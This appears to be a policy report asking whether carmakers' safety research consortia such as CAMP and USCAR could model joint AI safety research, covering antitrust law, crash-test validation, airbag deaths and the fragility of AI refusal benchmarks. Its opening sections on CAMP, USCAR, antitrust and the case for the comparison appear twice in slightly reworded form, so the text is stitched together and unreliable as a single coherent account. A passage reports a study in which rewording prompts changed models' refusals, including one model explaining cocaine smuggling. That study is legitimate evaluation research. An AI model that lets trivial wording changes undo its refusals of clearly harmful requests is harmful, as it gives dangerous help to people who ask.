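# Where automotive safety research consortia fail as models for joint AI safety research

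## What did the carmakers' research consortia do, and why might they be a model for AI?

A research consortium is a standing arrangement in which competing firms plan, fund and carry out research together. The big American carmakers have worked this way since 1988, and two of their consortia have done research on safety. Ford and General Motors formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) in 1995 to study how cars could help drivers avoid crashes, and the US government paid part of the cost. The United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR), formed in 1992, is the umbrella body for the Detroit carmakers' joint research, including safety research.

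The companies that train the most capable AI models are rivals too, and several writers on AI policy want them to research safety together. The carmakers look like a precedent because they competed hard but still cooperated on safety, with the government's help. Whether AI companies could do the same depends on what made the car consortia workable and how much of that also applies to AI.

### CAMP and its agreement of April 2001

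One cooperative agreement between CAMP and the US Department of Transportation shows how CAMP worked. The department is the parent of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. The agreement covered three projects over 42 months from April 1, 2001, at a total cost of $20,960,846 (Deering, 2002, *Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership Annual Report, April 2001*). Five carmakers took part (DaimlerChrysler, Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Toyota), along with Navigation Technologies, which made digital maps. CAMP managed and administered the agreement, while the companies did the research in whatever combination suited each project.

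Deering writes that federal funding "is provided at a 65 / 35 cost share" but does not say which share was the government's. The natural reading is that the government paid 65 percent, about $13.6 million, and the companies 35 percent, about $7.3 million. Ford's *Collaborative Efforts*, a later account by one of the founders, fits that reading because it describes the Department of Transportation as the funder of CAMP's work on communication between vehicles. But it gives no split either, so the government's 65 percent share remains an inference.

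Ford and General Motors ran the project on forward collision warning by themselves. Such a system warns a driver who is about to hit the car ahead. The warning is hard to time because it must come early enough to be useful but not so early that it annoys the driver. The companies' track tests suggested that at high closing speeds, a driver can wait longer to steer than to brake. A warning timed only for braking might therefore sound when a driver was about to change lanes anyway.

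Nissan and Toyota joined the two founders for a project on driver workload. They looked for practical measures of how much a navigation screen, phone or other device takes a driver's attention off the road, so that designers could decide which tasks to allow in a moving car. DaimlerChrysler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Navigation Technologies took part in the project on digital maps. They listed 61 safety applications that better maps might support, such as a warning before a sharp curve, picked the twelve most promising, and began working out what map data these would need.

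A rule for timing a warning, a measure of distraction and a specification for a map all come before any product that a customer could buy. That is roughly what people in the industry mean by pre-competitive research, whose results the partners all use before they compete on products. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *IVI Governance Structure* (1999), a planning paper for the federal program behind the 2001 agreement, set two practical tests for pre-competitive work. The work should lie within five to ten years of deployment, and the group doing it should be open to every recognized vehicle manufacturer that put in substantial money of its own.

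The same planning paper records that the three projects were the companies' idea. CAMP sent them to the department in August 1999 as an unsolicited proposal. Honda was one of the companies behind the proposal, but by 2001 it was no longer listed and Nissan had been added. Ford and General Motors had set up CAMP four years before the proposal, and the department used the existing consortium. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Current Activities*, a web page from some years later, gives the department too much credit by describing CAMP as a mechanism that the department's own program had established.

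Membership kept changing. By the third year of the program, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (2005) reported, BMW and Volkswagen had joined, and there was a fourth project, on short-range radio between vehicles. Ford describes a later CAMP consortium of eight carmakers or groups, including Honda, Hyundai-Kia and Mercedes, formed to finish the pre-competitive work that the government needed before deciding in 2013 whether to go ahead with vehicle-to-vehicle safety systems. In another project, which CAMP completed with NHTSA in 2010, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes and two parts suppliers, Continental and Delphi, wrote minimum performance requirements and test procedures for brakes that apply themselves when a crash is imminent. Funding also grew. According to Gardner Web's *DOT Plans $45 Million Grant for Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Research*, the Department of Transportation intended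 to give CAMP about $45 million for a five-year program on links between cars and the roadside.

### USCAR

USCAR has had fewer members than CAMP and has covered far more than safety. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler created it to keep track of their growing number of joint projects. The first of these projects, in 1988, concerned polymer composites for car and truck parts. In the Los Angeles Times article *Big 3 U.S. Auto Firms Team Up on Key Projects*, a Ford engineer on that project said it started when the engineers showed one another their work and realized that they "were all doing the same things."

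The companies' motive for forming USCAR in 1992 was largely commercial. The American industry had just been through its worst year, the carmakers and the federal government both wanted to pool talent against Japanese competition, and the three companies had turned away foreign carmakers that asked to join their battery consortium. This matters when USCAR is cited as a safety precedent, because safety was only one of its many subjects and the companies cooperated partly to compete better with foreign rivals.

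USCAR has kept its administration small. WardsAuto, a trade publication, described the member companies' research vice presidents as its de facto board. In *Presentation to the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of National Energy Laboratories*, Zimmer (2014), then USCAR's executive director, counted more than 500 active participants in over 40 teams and groups, with fewer than 15 administrative staff. USCAR now lists its members as Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler, and safety as one of its six research areas. The federal government has partly funded many of its projects, according to the automotive trade magazine AI Online.

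USCAR's best-known safety product is probably WorldSID, a crash-test dummy that represents a man in a side impact. USCAR's Occupant Safety Research Partnership began developing the dummy, and from 2006 to 2008 it helped NHTSA evaluate it for the federal side-impact test. According to Ford, which is an interested party, NHTSA concluded that WorldSID resembled a human body more closely than the dummy in the existing regulation. The example shows the kind of object that rivals were willing to build together, one that every carmaker needs but that doesn't lead anyone to buy a particular car.

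### What AI companies do, and why they are wary of each other

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In simple terms, it runs a huge amount of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts the data well. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, and sells access to it. Because nobody writes out the model's behavior line by line, its developers have to discover much of what it can do after building it, which is a large part of why safety research exists as a separate activity.

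*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that year attended by AI scientists from several countries. It divides AI safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can help somebody break into a computer network. A safety technique is a method meant to make a model less likely to cause harm, such as training it to refuse that kind of help. Researchers worry about dangers ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to models that deceive the people meant to oversee them.

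Companies that share these worries hesitate to work on them together partly because of antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. In the United States the central provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever reasons the parties give. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits.

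Joint safety research would normally fall under the second, milder standard. But some of the most useful agreements AI companies could make look anticompetitive. Suppose several of them promised to stop developing a type of model as soon as an evaluation showed a dangerous ability, and to resume only when they had adequate protections. A safety researcher would consider this prudent, but an antitrust lawyer would also see an agreement among competitors to restrict output, one of the things the Sherman Act was written to prevent. Sharing details of unreleased models is a less clear-cut problem, but it can reveal a company's plans to its rivals.

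Uncertainty about antitrust law by itself discourages some collaboration. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites a Supreme Court warning that businesspeople who fear prosecution may avoid lawful and useful conduct because it is close to what the law forbids. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A special statute eases antitrust law for joint research, and the carmakers used it, but as Felstead points out, it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

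It is hard to say how much research antitrust law has prevented. Felstead's evidence is mostly what the companies say about themselves. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has for example asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. He also mentions that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on the market, and he suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. That is possible, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well.

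### The case for the comparison

Writing about AI mentions cars fairly often, but usually to make a point about something other than research consortia. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for treating safety as a matter of drivers and roads and ignoring the design of the car. The paper concludes that AI safety should concentrate on the harms people suffer now, in the settings where they use the systems. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) uses seatbelts and driver training to argue that people who use AI need training too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault to illustrate that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians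 endangered by a car that cannot stop.

Those who do call for joint safety work among AI companies cite other precedents. *The Singapore Consensus* cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. Brookings cites the self-regulating bodies of American finance and electric power, and the government's 2014 reassurance to companies that they could exchange information on cyber threats. None of these arguments rests on CAMP or USCAR, so this report has to build the comparison from the consortia's record and the general case for joint AI safety research. In fairness, it should make the comparison as strong as the material allows.

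One reason to treat the consortia as a model for AI is that joint research can save money and effort. When the carmakers' engineers discovered in 1988 that they were all doing the same things, their companies had been paying for the same knowledge three times. AI companies duplicate work in a similar way when each designs its own test for the same dangerous ability. Felstead (2025) expects joint work to reduce this duplication, catch dangers that one company's testers would miss, and help smaller developers that cannot afford enough computing power for thorough tests. That paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also discusses the antitrust problem at greater length.

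People sometimes say that a consortium pays for work that no member would fund alone. In CAMP's case, the reason was probably not a shortage of money. If the companies' share in 2001 was $7.3 million, it averaged about $1.2 million each over three and a half years. Any of the carmakers could have paid the whole sum, but none had a reason to. The Department of Transportation's planning paper counted common functions and intuitive design among the things that would make drivers accept the new systems, and a carmaker cannot make its warnings consistent with everyone else's by working alone. The same is true of an AI evaluation meant to let outsiders compare one company's model with another's. This seems to me the stronger argument for a consortium, because it does not depend on anybody being short of money.

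## What did the carmakers' research consortia do, and why might they be a model for AI?

A research consortium is a standing arrangement in which competing firms plan, fund and carry out research together. The big American carmakers have worked this way since 1988, and two of their consortia have done research on safety. Ford and General Motors formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) in 1995 to study how cars could help drivers avoid crashes, and the US government funded part of the work. The United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR), founded in 1992, is the umbrella body for the Detroit carmakers' joint research, including safety research.

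The companies that train the most capable AI models are also rivals, and several writers on AI policy want them to research safety together. The carmakers seem to offer a precedent, because they competed hard but still cooperated on safety, with the government's help. Whether AI companies could do the same depends on what made the car consortia workable and how much of that applies to AI.

### CAMP and its agreement of April 2001

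A cooperative agreement between CAMP and the US Department of Transportation shows how CAMP worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, is part of the department. The agreement covered three projects over 42 months from April 1, 2001, at a total cost of $20,960,846 (Deering, 2002, *Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership Annual Report, April 2001*). Five carmakers (DaimlerChrysler, Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Toyota) and a digital map company, Navigation Technologies, took part. CAMP managed the agreement and handled the administration, while the companies did the research in whatever combination suited each project.

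Deering writes that federal funding "is provided at a 65 / 35 cost share" but does not say which share was the government's. The natural reading is that the government paid 65 percent, about $13.6 million, and the companies paid 35 percent, about $7.3 million. Ford's *Collaborative Efforts*, a later account by one of the founders, fits that reading because it describes the Department of Transportation as the funder of CAMP's work on communication between vehicles. But it gives no split either, so the 65 percent is an inference.

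Ford and General Motors ran the project on forward collision warning by themselves. Such a system alerts a driver who is about to run into the car ahead, and it has to do so early enough to be useful but not so early that it becomes a nuisance. Their track tests suggested that at high closing speeds, a driver can wait longer to steer around the car ahead than to brake for it. A warning timed on braking alone might therefore sound for drivers who were about to change lanes anyway.

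Nissan and Toyota joined the two founders for a project on driver workload. It aimed to find practical measures of how much a navigation screen, phone or other device takes a driver's attention off the road, so that designers could decide which tasks to allow in a moving car. A different group, made up of DaimlerChrysler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Navigation Technologies, worked on digital maps. They listed 61 safety applications that better maps might support, such as a warning before a sharp curve, picked the twelve most promising, and worked out what map data those would need.

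All of this work, such as a rule for timing a warning, a measure of distraction or a specification for a map, came before any product that a customer could buy. That is roughly what people in the industry mean by pre-competitive research, whose results the partners all use before they compete on products. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *IVI Governance Structure* (1999), a planning paper for the federal program behind the 2001 agreement, set two practical tests for such research. The work should be within five to ten years of deployment, and the group doing it should be open to every recognized vehicle manufacturer that put in substantial money of its own.

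The same planning paper records that the three projects were the companies' idea. CAMP sent them to the department in August 1999 as an unsolicited proposal. Honda was one of the companies behind the proposal, but by 2001 it was no longer on the list and Nissan had joined. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Current Activities*, a web page from some years later, describes CAMP as a mechanism that the department's own program had established. That overstates the department's role, because Ford and General Motors had set up CAMP four years before the proposal. Still, government money was a prospect from the start. In May 1995, NHTSA announced a program of cooperative agreements to speed up collision avoidance technology (Federal Register, 1995).

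Membership kept changing after 2001. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (2005) reported that by the program's third year, BMW and Volkswagen had joined and there was a fourth project, on short-range radio between vehicles. Ford describes a later, related consortium within CAMP in which eight carmakers or groups, including Honda, Hyundai-Kia and Mercedes, worked to finish the pre-competitive research the government needed for a 2013 decision on vehicle-to-vehicle safety systems. In another project, which CAMP completed with NHTSA in 2010, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes and two parts suppliers, Continental and Delphi, wrote minimum performance requirements for brakes that apply themselves when a crash is imminent. Funding also grew. According to Gardner Web's *DOT Plans $45 Million Grant for Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Research*, the Department of Transportation intended to give CAMP about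 $45 million for a five-year program on links between cars and the roadside.

### USCAR

USCAR has had fewer members than CAMP and has covered far more than safety. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler created it to keep track of their growing number of joint projects. The first of these, in 1988, concerned polymer composites for car and truck parts. A Ford engineer on that project said in the Los Angeles Times' *Big 3 U.S. Auto Firms Team Up on Key Projects* that it started when the engineers showed one another their work and realized that they "were all doing the same things."

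The motive for forming USCAR in 1992 was largely commercial. The American car industry had just had its worst year, the three companies and the federal government wanted to pool talent against Japanese competition, and the companies had turned away foreign carmakers that tried to join their battery consortium. Any use of USCAR as a safety precedent should take account of this motive, and of the fact that safety was one of many subjects it covered.

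USCAR has kept its administration small. WardsAuto, a trade publication, described the member companies' research vice presidents as its de facto board. In *Presentation to the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of National Energy Laboratories*, Zimmer (2014), then USCAR's executive director, counted more than 500 active participants in over 40 teams and groups, with fewer than 15 administrative staff. USCAR now lists its members as Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, and includes safety among its six research areas. The federal government has paid for part of many of its projects, according to the automotive trade magazine AI Online.

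USCAR's Occupant Safety Research Partnership began developing WorldSID, a crash-test dummy that represents a man in a side impact, and from 2006 to 2008 helped NHTSA evaluate it for the federal side-impact test. Ford, which is an interested party, reports that NHTSA found WorldSID more like a human body than the dummy in the existing regulation. WorldSID shows the kind of tool rivals were willing to build together, one that every carmaker needs but that doesn't give people a reason to buy a particular car.

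### What AI companies do, and why they are wary of working together

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Put simply, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts an enormous quantity of text and other data well. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, and sells access to it. Because nobody writes the model's behavior line by line, its developers have to find out much of what it can do after they have made it. This is a large part of why safety research exists as a separate activity.

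*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several countries, divides AI safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. Most of this research concerns evaluations and safety techniques. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. A safety technique is a method for making a model less likely to cause harm, such as training it to refuse that kind of help. Researchers are concerned about dangers ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to models that deceive the people overseeing them.

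Companies with such worries in common hesitate to work on them together partly because of antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. In the United States the central provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever reasons the parties give. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

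Most joint safety research would probably get the milder treatment, but some of the most useful agreements AI companies could make look anticompetitive. Suppose several of them promised to stop developing a type of model as soon as an evaluation showed a dangerous ability, and to resume only when they had adequate protections. A safety researcher would call this prudent, but an antitrust lawyer would also see an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which is close to the center of what the Sherman Act forbids. Sharing details of unreleased models is less clearly a problem, but it can also reveal a company's plans to its rivals.

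Uncertainty about the law is itself a deterrent. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites a Supreme Court warning that businesspeople who fear prosecution may avoid lawful and useful conduct because it is close to what the law forbids. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the antitrust laws, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A special statute softens the law for joint research, but as Felstead points out, it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

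It is hard to say how much research antitrust law has prevented. Felstead relies mostly on companies' own statements, such as a request from the AI developer Anthropic for clarity on how far the law lets AI companies cooperate on safety. He also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on the market in their joint evaluation in 2025. He suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, but commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well.

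### The case for the comparison

Writing about AI mentions cars fairly often, usually to support some other point. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that attacked the car industry for treating safety as a matter of drivers and roads and ignoring the design of the car. It argues that AI safety work should likewise concentrate on the harms people suffer now, in the settings where they use the systems. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) uses seatbelts and driver training to argue that people who use AI need training too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault to show that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians endangered by a car that cannot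 stop.

Those who call for joint safety work among AI companies cite other precedents. *The Singapore Consensus* cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. Brookings cites the industry bodies that write rules for American finance and electric power under government supervision, and the official assurance to companies in 2014 that they could exchange information on cyber threats. None of these arguments relies on CAMP or USCAR. Anyone who proposes the carmakers' consortia as a model for AI companies therefore has to build the comparison from the consortia's record and the general case for joint AI safety research.

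The first argument for using the consortia as a model is that joint research can avoid duplicated work. In 1988, the carmakers' engineers discovered that they were all doing the same things, which meant their companies had been paying three times for the same knowledge. AI companies are in a similar position when each designs its own test for the same dangerous ability. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a longer treatment of the antitrust problem, Felstead (2025) expects joint work to reduce such duplication, catch dangers that one company's testers would miss, and help smaller developers that cannot afford enough computing power for thorough tests.

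A bolder version of the argument is that a consortium pays for work that no member would fund alone. The CAMP figures support this, though the obstacle wasn't a lack of money. If the companies' share in 2001 was $7.3 million, it came to about $1.2 million each on average, over three and a half years. Any of the carmakers could have paid the whole sum, but none had a reason to. The Department of Transportation's planning paper listed common functions among the things that would make drivers accept the new systems, and a carmaker cannot make its warnings consistent with everyone else's by working alone. Similarly, an AI evaluation meant to let outsiders compare different companies' models is of little use until rivals adopt it too, even if the company that developed it could easily fund it alone.

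The carmakers also kept selling rival cars to the same buyers throughout. The agreement made this easy because a company could join the project on maps and stay out of the one on collision warning. The map project needed precise motion sensors that fell under US arms export controls, and some of the partners were foreign, so CAMP registered with the State Department and obtained approval for the technical discussions. AI companies also worry about secrets, and CAMP is an example of a consortium that handled a sensitive subject by getting government approval.

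The carmakers also had legal protection. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2017) records that General Motors, Ford, Hyundai-Kia and Nissan told the antitrust authorities about another joint venture on vehicle communications, and that they did so to limit the damages a private plaintiff could win from them. By then carmakers had been doing this kind of joint research for more than twenty years.

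Work by Askell and colleagues suggests that the arrangement might suit AI. They treat safety among AI companies as a collective action problem: most would prefer to develop carefully, but each fears falling behind a rival that does not. They argue that cooperation is more likely under five conditions: the companies trust each other; all gain much if all cooperate; none loses much if it cooperates and the others do not; none gains much by cheating; and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. A consortium like CAMP plausibly helps with the first three. A company commits a known sum to a defined project, so its exposure is small, and people who have finished one project together have some reason to trust each other in the next. Working together on shared research problems is also one of the four strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend.

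AI companies already cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme, although few details of the scheme are public. A consortium like the carmakers' would go further, because the rival companies' own researchers would work together.

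### How to test an analogy

An institution that works in one field may not work in another, even if the two look alike. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that people used the analogy for different purposes. Some borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy, some looked for mistakes to avoid, and some wanted to show that radical proposals had once been seriously considered. A loose resemblance is enough for these purposes, but setting up a CAMP for AI would mean copying an institution, which requires a close resemblance between the two fields.

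Testing a precedent means identifying the conditions that made it work and checking whether the new case meets each of them. For example, Hatz's review discusses a proposal for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency tracks nuclear material, which is physical, but AI models are software that inspectors cannot count or weigh, so the comparison fails on that condition. The advanced chips used to train the models, however, are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Several scholars have therefore proposed controlling chips instead of inspecting models. The fit is still imperfect, because chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than nuclear material. Even so, the test was useful because finding the failed condition made it clear which part of the precedent to keep.

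The method has a limit. History ran once, and a single record cannot prove which of the things present when the carmakers cooperated were necessary and which merely happened to be there. With that reservation, these are the conditions to look for:

- The companies could measure safety in physical tests, and a second test site could repeat the results.
- They worked on separable components, meaning parts that a company can design, test, buy and share without revealing or changing the rest of the product.
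- Cars changed slowly enough for a project of 42 months to finish while its results still mattered.
- Each partner gained enough to keep paying, although companies outside the consortium could read the published reports.
- A government department with a safety regulator inside it supervised the work and put up much of the money.
- Antitrust law left room for the arrangement.

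## Can an AI model be tested the way a car is?

Rival companies can do research together only if they agree on what counts as a result. Carmakers usually could agree, because a physical test should produce much the same result whichever company runs it. Writers on AI policy often compare AI companies' tests of their models to crash tests. For a consortium, the comparison is useful only if an AI company has as much reason to believe a rival's test results as Ford had to believe General Motors's.

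### How a crash test earns trust

NHTSA has run frontal crash tests for car buyers since 1979, under its New Car Assessment Program. Every car goes through the same crash, hitting a barrier at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies in the two front seats. Instruments in the dummies record the force on the head, the peak acceleration of the chest and the load on each thighbone. Each measurement corresponds to a kind of injury, and physics explains why a car that slows its occupants more gently should hurt them less.

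A car that does well in a barrier test may or may not protect people on the road. Kahane (1994) studied this for NHTSA in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, and his main difficulty was separating the effect of the car from the effect of its driver. In the late 1980s, recent models of the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths per million registered cars a year, while the Volvo 740 and 760 had 60. The two cars attracted very different drivers, so the nearly ninefold difference in death rates doesn't measure how much less protection the Corvette gave.

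Kahane got around this by studying head-on collisions, where it hardly matters which driver was speeding because both are in the same crash. He found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. Drivers of lighter cars fare worse in these crashes, and women and older people are more easily injured. He therefore calculated how many deaths to expect using only the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, and compared that with the actual number.

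Take the chest measurement. In 125 of the collisions, one car was a model whose dummy had recorded more than 56 times the acceleration of gravity (56 g), and the other was a model at or below that figure. Among drivers of the cars with the worse chest result, Kahane expected 68.2 deaths and counted 80. Among drivers of the others he expected 77.6 and counted 74. The second group therefore had a 19 percent lower risk of dying:

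1 − (74 / 80) ÷ (77.6 / 68.2) = 0.19

When he combined the head, chest and leg measurements into one score, good cars had an average advantage of 20 to 25 percent over poor ones of equal weight. He warned that this did not guarantee the same advantage for any particular model, and that the study could not show how much the testing program had caused cars to improve.

This is good evidence, but it came fifteen years after the tests began, and until then car buyers relied on scores that nobody had properly checked against deaths. Researchers had looked for such a correlation since the program's first years, with little success. The dummies wore belts and most people who died in crashes did not, so there were too few comparable deaths to study until the states passed laws requiring belts.

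### CAMP's tests for collision warnings

Crash tests were already old when CAMP began work, but CAMP had to invent a test for forward collision warning devices. It did this in a project that ran from February 1996 to March 1999, before the 2001 agreement. NHTSA's *Development and Validation of Functional Definitions and Evaluation Procedures* (1999), the project's final report, describes how CAMP developed the test.

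The researchers first needed to know how people brake when they believe they are about to crash. Earlier data came almost entirely from driving simulators. CAMP instead built a dummy car, a molded copy of the rear half of a sedan mounted on a shock-absorbing trailer, which another car towed on a collapsible beam. A driver could hit it at up to 10 miles per hour above its own speed without lasting damage. On a closed track, 108 drivers approached it at 30 to 60 miles per hour and braked at the last moment they dared, more than 3,800 times in total. They decided when to brake based on how hard they would have to brake, whereas previous studies had suggested that the decision depended on how many seconds were left.

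From these trials CAMP derived limits on when a warning may sound. If *v* is the car's speed in meters per second, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the rate of braking, the distance needed to stop behind a stationary car is

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

CAMP calculated the latest acceptable warning by assuming a reaction time of 1.18 seconds, which 85 percent of surprised drivers could match, and braking of 0.260 + 0.00723*v*, in units of g. It calculated the earliest by assuming a reaction time of 1.52 seconds and gentler braking, which is 0.165 + 0.00877*v* for a stationary car ahead. At 30 miles per hour, ignoring any delay in the device, the warning must therefore come between about 53 and 42 meters from the stopped car.

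To check the timing of the warning, the researchers had a lead car brake sharply and unexpectedly with its brake lights disabled. The driver behind was either chatting or searching the dashboard for an indicator light that did not exist. With the warning, 104 of 108 drivers avoided hitting the target.

CAMP then wrote 26 test procedures for the device. In 17 of them, the device must give a warning, for example when the car approaches a motorcycle riding between two trucks, and it fails if any of these warnings is late. In the other nine, such as driving toward an overhead sign at the crest of a hill, it must not give one. The procedures specified what the device should achieve but let the manufacturer choose how, so that radar and laser systems could both be tested.

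CAMP validated its tests less thoroughly than it designed them. It proposed 26 but ran only five, chosen mainly because they were the hardest to carry out, in over 100 trials at a General Motors proving ground in Michigan and an independent track in Ohio. The driver studies all took place in clear daylight on a straight, dry road. The lead car also transmitted its speed and braking to the car behind, whereas a real device would have to measure these with its own sensors. The procedures assumed that drivers avoid crashes only by braking, which CAMP's later track work on steering showed to be too simple. Nobody could compare the results with road deaths, as Kahane had done, because the devices were only just coming onto the market. NHTSA's report left that comparison to later studies of cars in traffic.

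### The argument that AI tests have no theory behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and much AI evaluation consists of running models on benchmarks. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators wrongly treat benchmarks as crash tests. Engineers know which variables decide the outcome of a crash, chiefly the car's speed and construction, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers per hour to withstand slower ones too. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for a language model. A model may answer benchmark questions correctly by exploiting an accidental pattern in them, called a shortcut, and then fail the same task in another form.

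Stanovsky and colleagues used an existing benchmark to show how fragile the scores are. It contains 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies, and a model scores well by refusing them. They took ten requests from each of 16 categories and produced 20 versions of each request by changing capital letters, punctuation or the polite phrases around it, without changing what was asked. They gave all the versions to 11 models and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a refusal.

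For most of the models, the score under the most favorable wording was at least 5 percent higher than under the least favorable. For Mixtral 8x7B, the difference was 20 percent. On 160 requests, those figures amount to about 8 and 32 changed verdicts. One model refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine when the prompt began by telling it that it was a helpful assistant, but explained it when the prompt began with a plain request for help. A crash test with this defect would rate the same car differently after an irrelevant change, such as a new color of paint on the barrier.

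The experiment tested open models, which anybody can download. Several had only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none was among the most capable even in 2025. Frontier companies train their models harder to refuse, so the range for those models could be narrower, but it could also be just as wide, and this experiment can't settle which. We also can't learn much from refusals about the dangers that worry frontier developers most, such as a model's ability to break into a network or the chance that it would deceive its overseers.

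The measurement also has problems. An automated judge makes mistakes, and the format of an answer may influence it, but Stanovsky and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with those of human judges. They also report no repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the spread could come from chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. They do find statistically significant differences between wordings in a median of 11 out of 45 pairs. But 20 wordings make 190 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain where the figure of 45 comes from.

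Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance is a poor guide to behavior in the real world, but they compared benchmark scores only with scores on a reworded benchmark. The most important gap in their evidence is the lack of data on harms from actual use. Kahane collected such data and checked whether better-scoring products caused fewer harms. A noisy test can still pass that check, as the car tests did. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, compared NHTSA's crash-test results with the manufacturers' own and questioned in *Highway Safety* whether the government's tests gave consistent results. It nevertheless found a statistically significant relationship between the injuries the tests predicted and the rate at which drivers died.

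So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a refusal score from a single wording is unreliable, at least for models like these. Anyone who publishes such a score should try many wordings and report the spread. Testers could fix this flaw in their method without first understanding how the model works.

### What crash tests missed

The theory behind crash tests is also less complete than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Kahane found that the load on a dummy's thighbones predicted whether real drivers died, but he could not fully explain why, since leg injuries alone are seldom fatal. His best guess was that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. The thighbone load was a useful indicator even though nobody had worked out its connection with death. Critics say that AI benchmarks have a similarly unexplained connection with the outcomes they are meant to predict.

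Airbags are a more serious case because the physical test contributed to the harm. The federal standard required cars to pass a 30-mile-per-hour barrier crash with unbelted dummies the size of an average man, and another with belted dummies. The unbelted test made sense in the 1980s, when the vast majority of people killed in cars were not wearing belts. But an airbag has to fill very quickly to catch a large unbelted body, and some designs inflated with enough force to kill anyone within a few inches of the bag. Children slid forward into that space when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat in it.

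According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, airbags have killed more than 290 people in minor or moderate crashes since 1990, most of them children and infants. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) reports that 351 children aged 12 or under died in frontal crashes from 1990 to 2003 in seats with the first type of airbag, and that the airbag killed 146 of them in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Airbags also saved an estimated 16,905 drivers and older passengers by the end of 2004, so the standard did far more good than harm.

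These deaths count against the claim that a car which withstands a fast crash will withstand a slower one. The cars had passed the test at 30 miles per hour, but children were killed in gentler crashes by airbags designed for the harder one. The claim holds for a car's metal structure, but not for a car with a component that reacts to the crash. The test could not reveal the problem because nobody had put a child-sized dummy close to the airbag.

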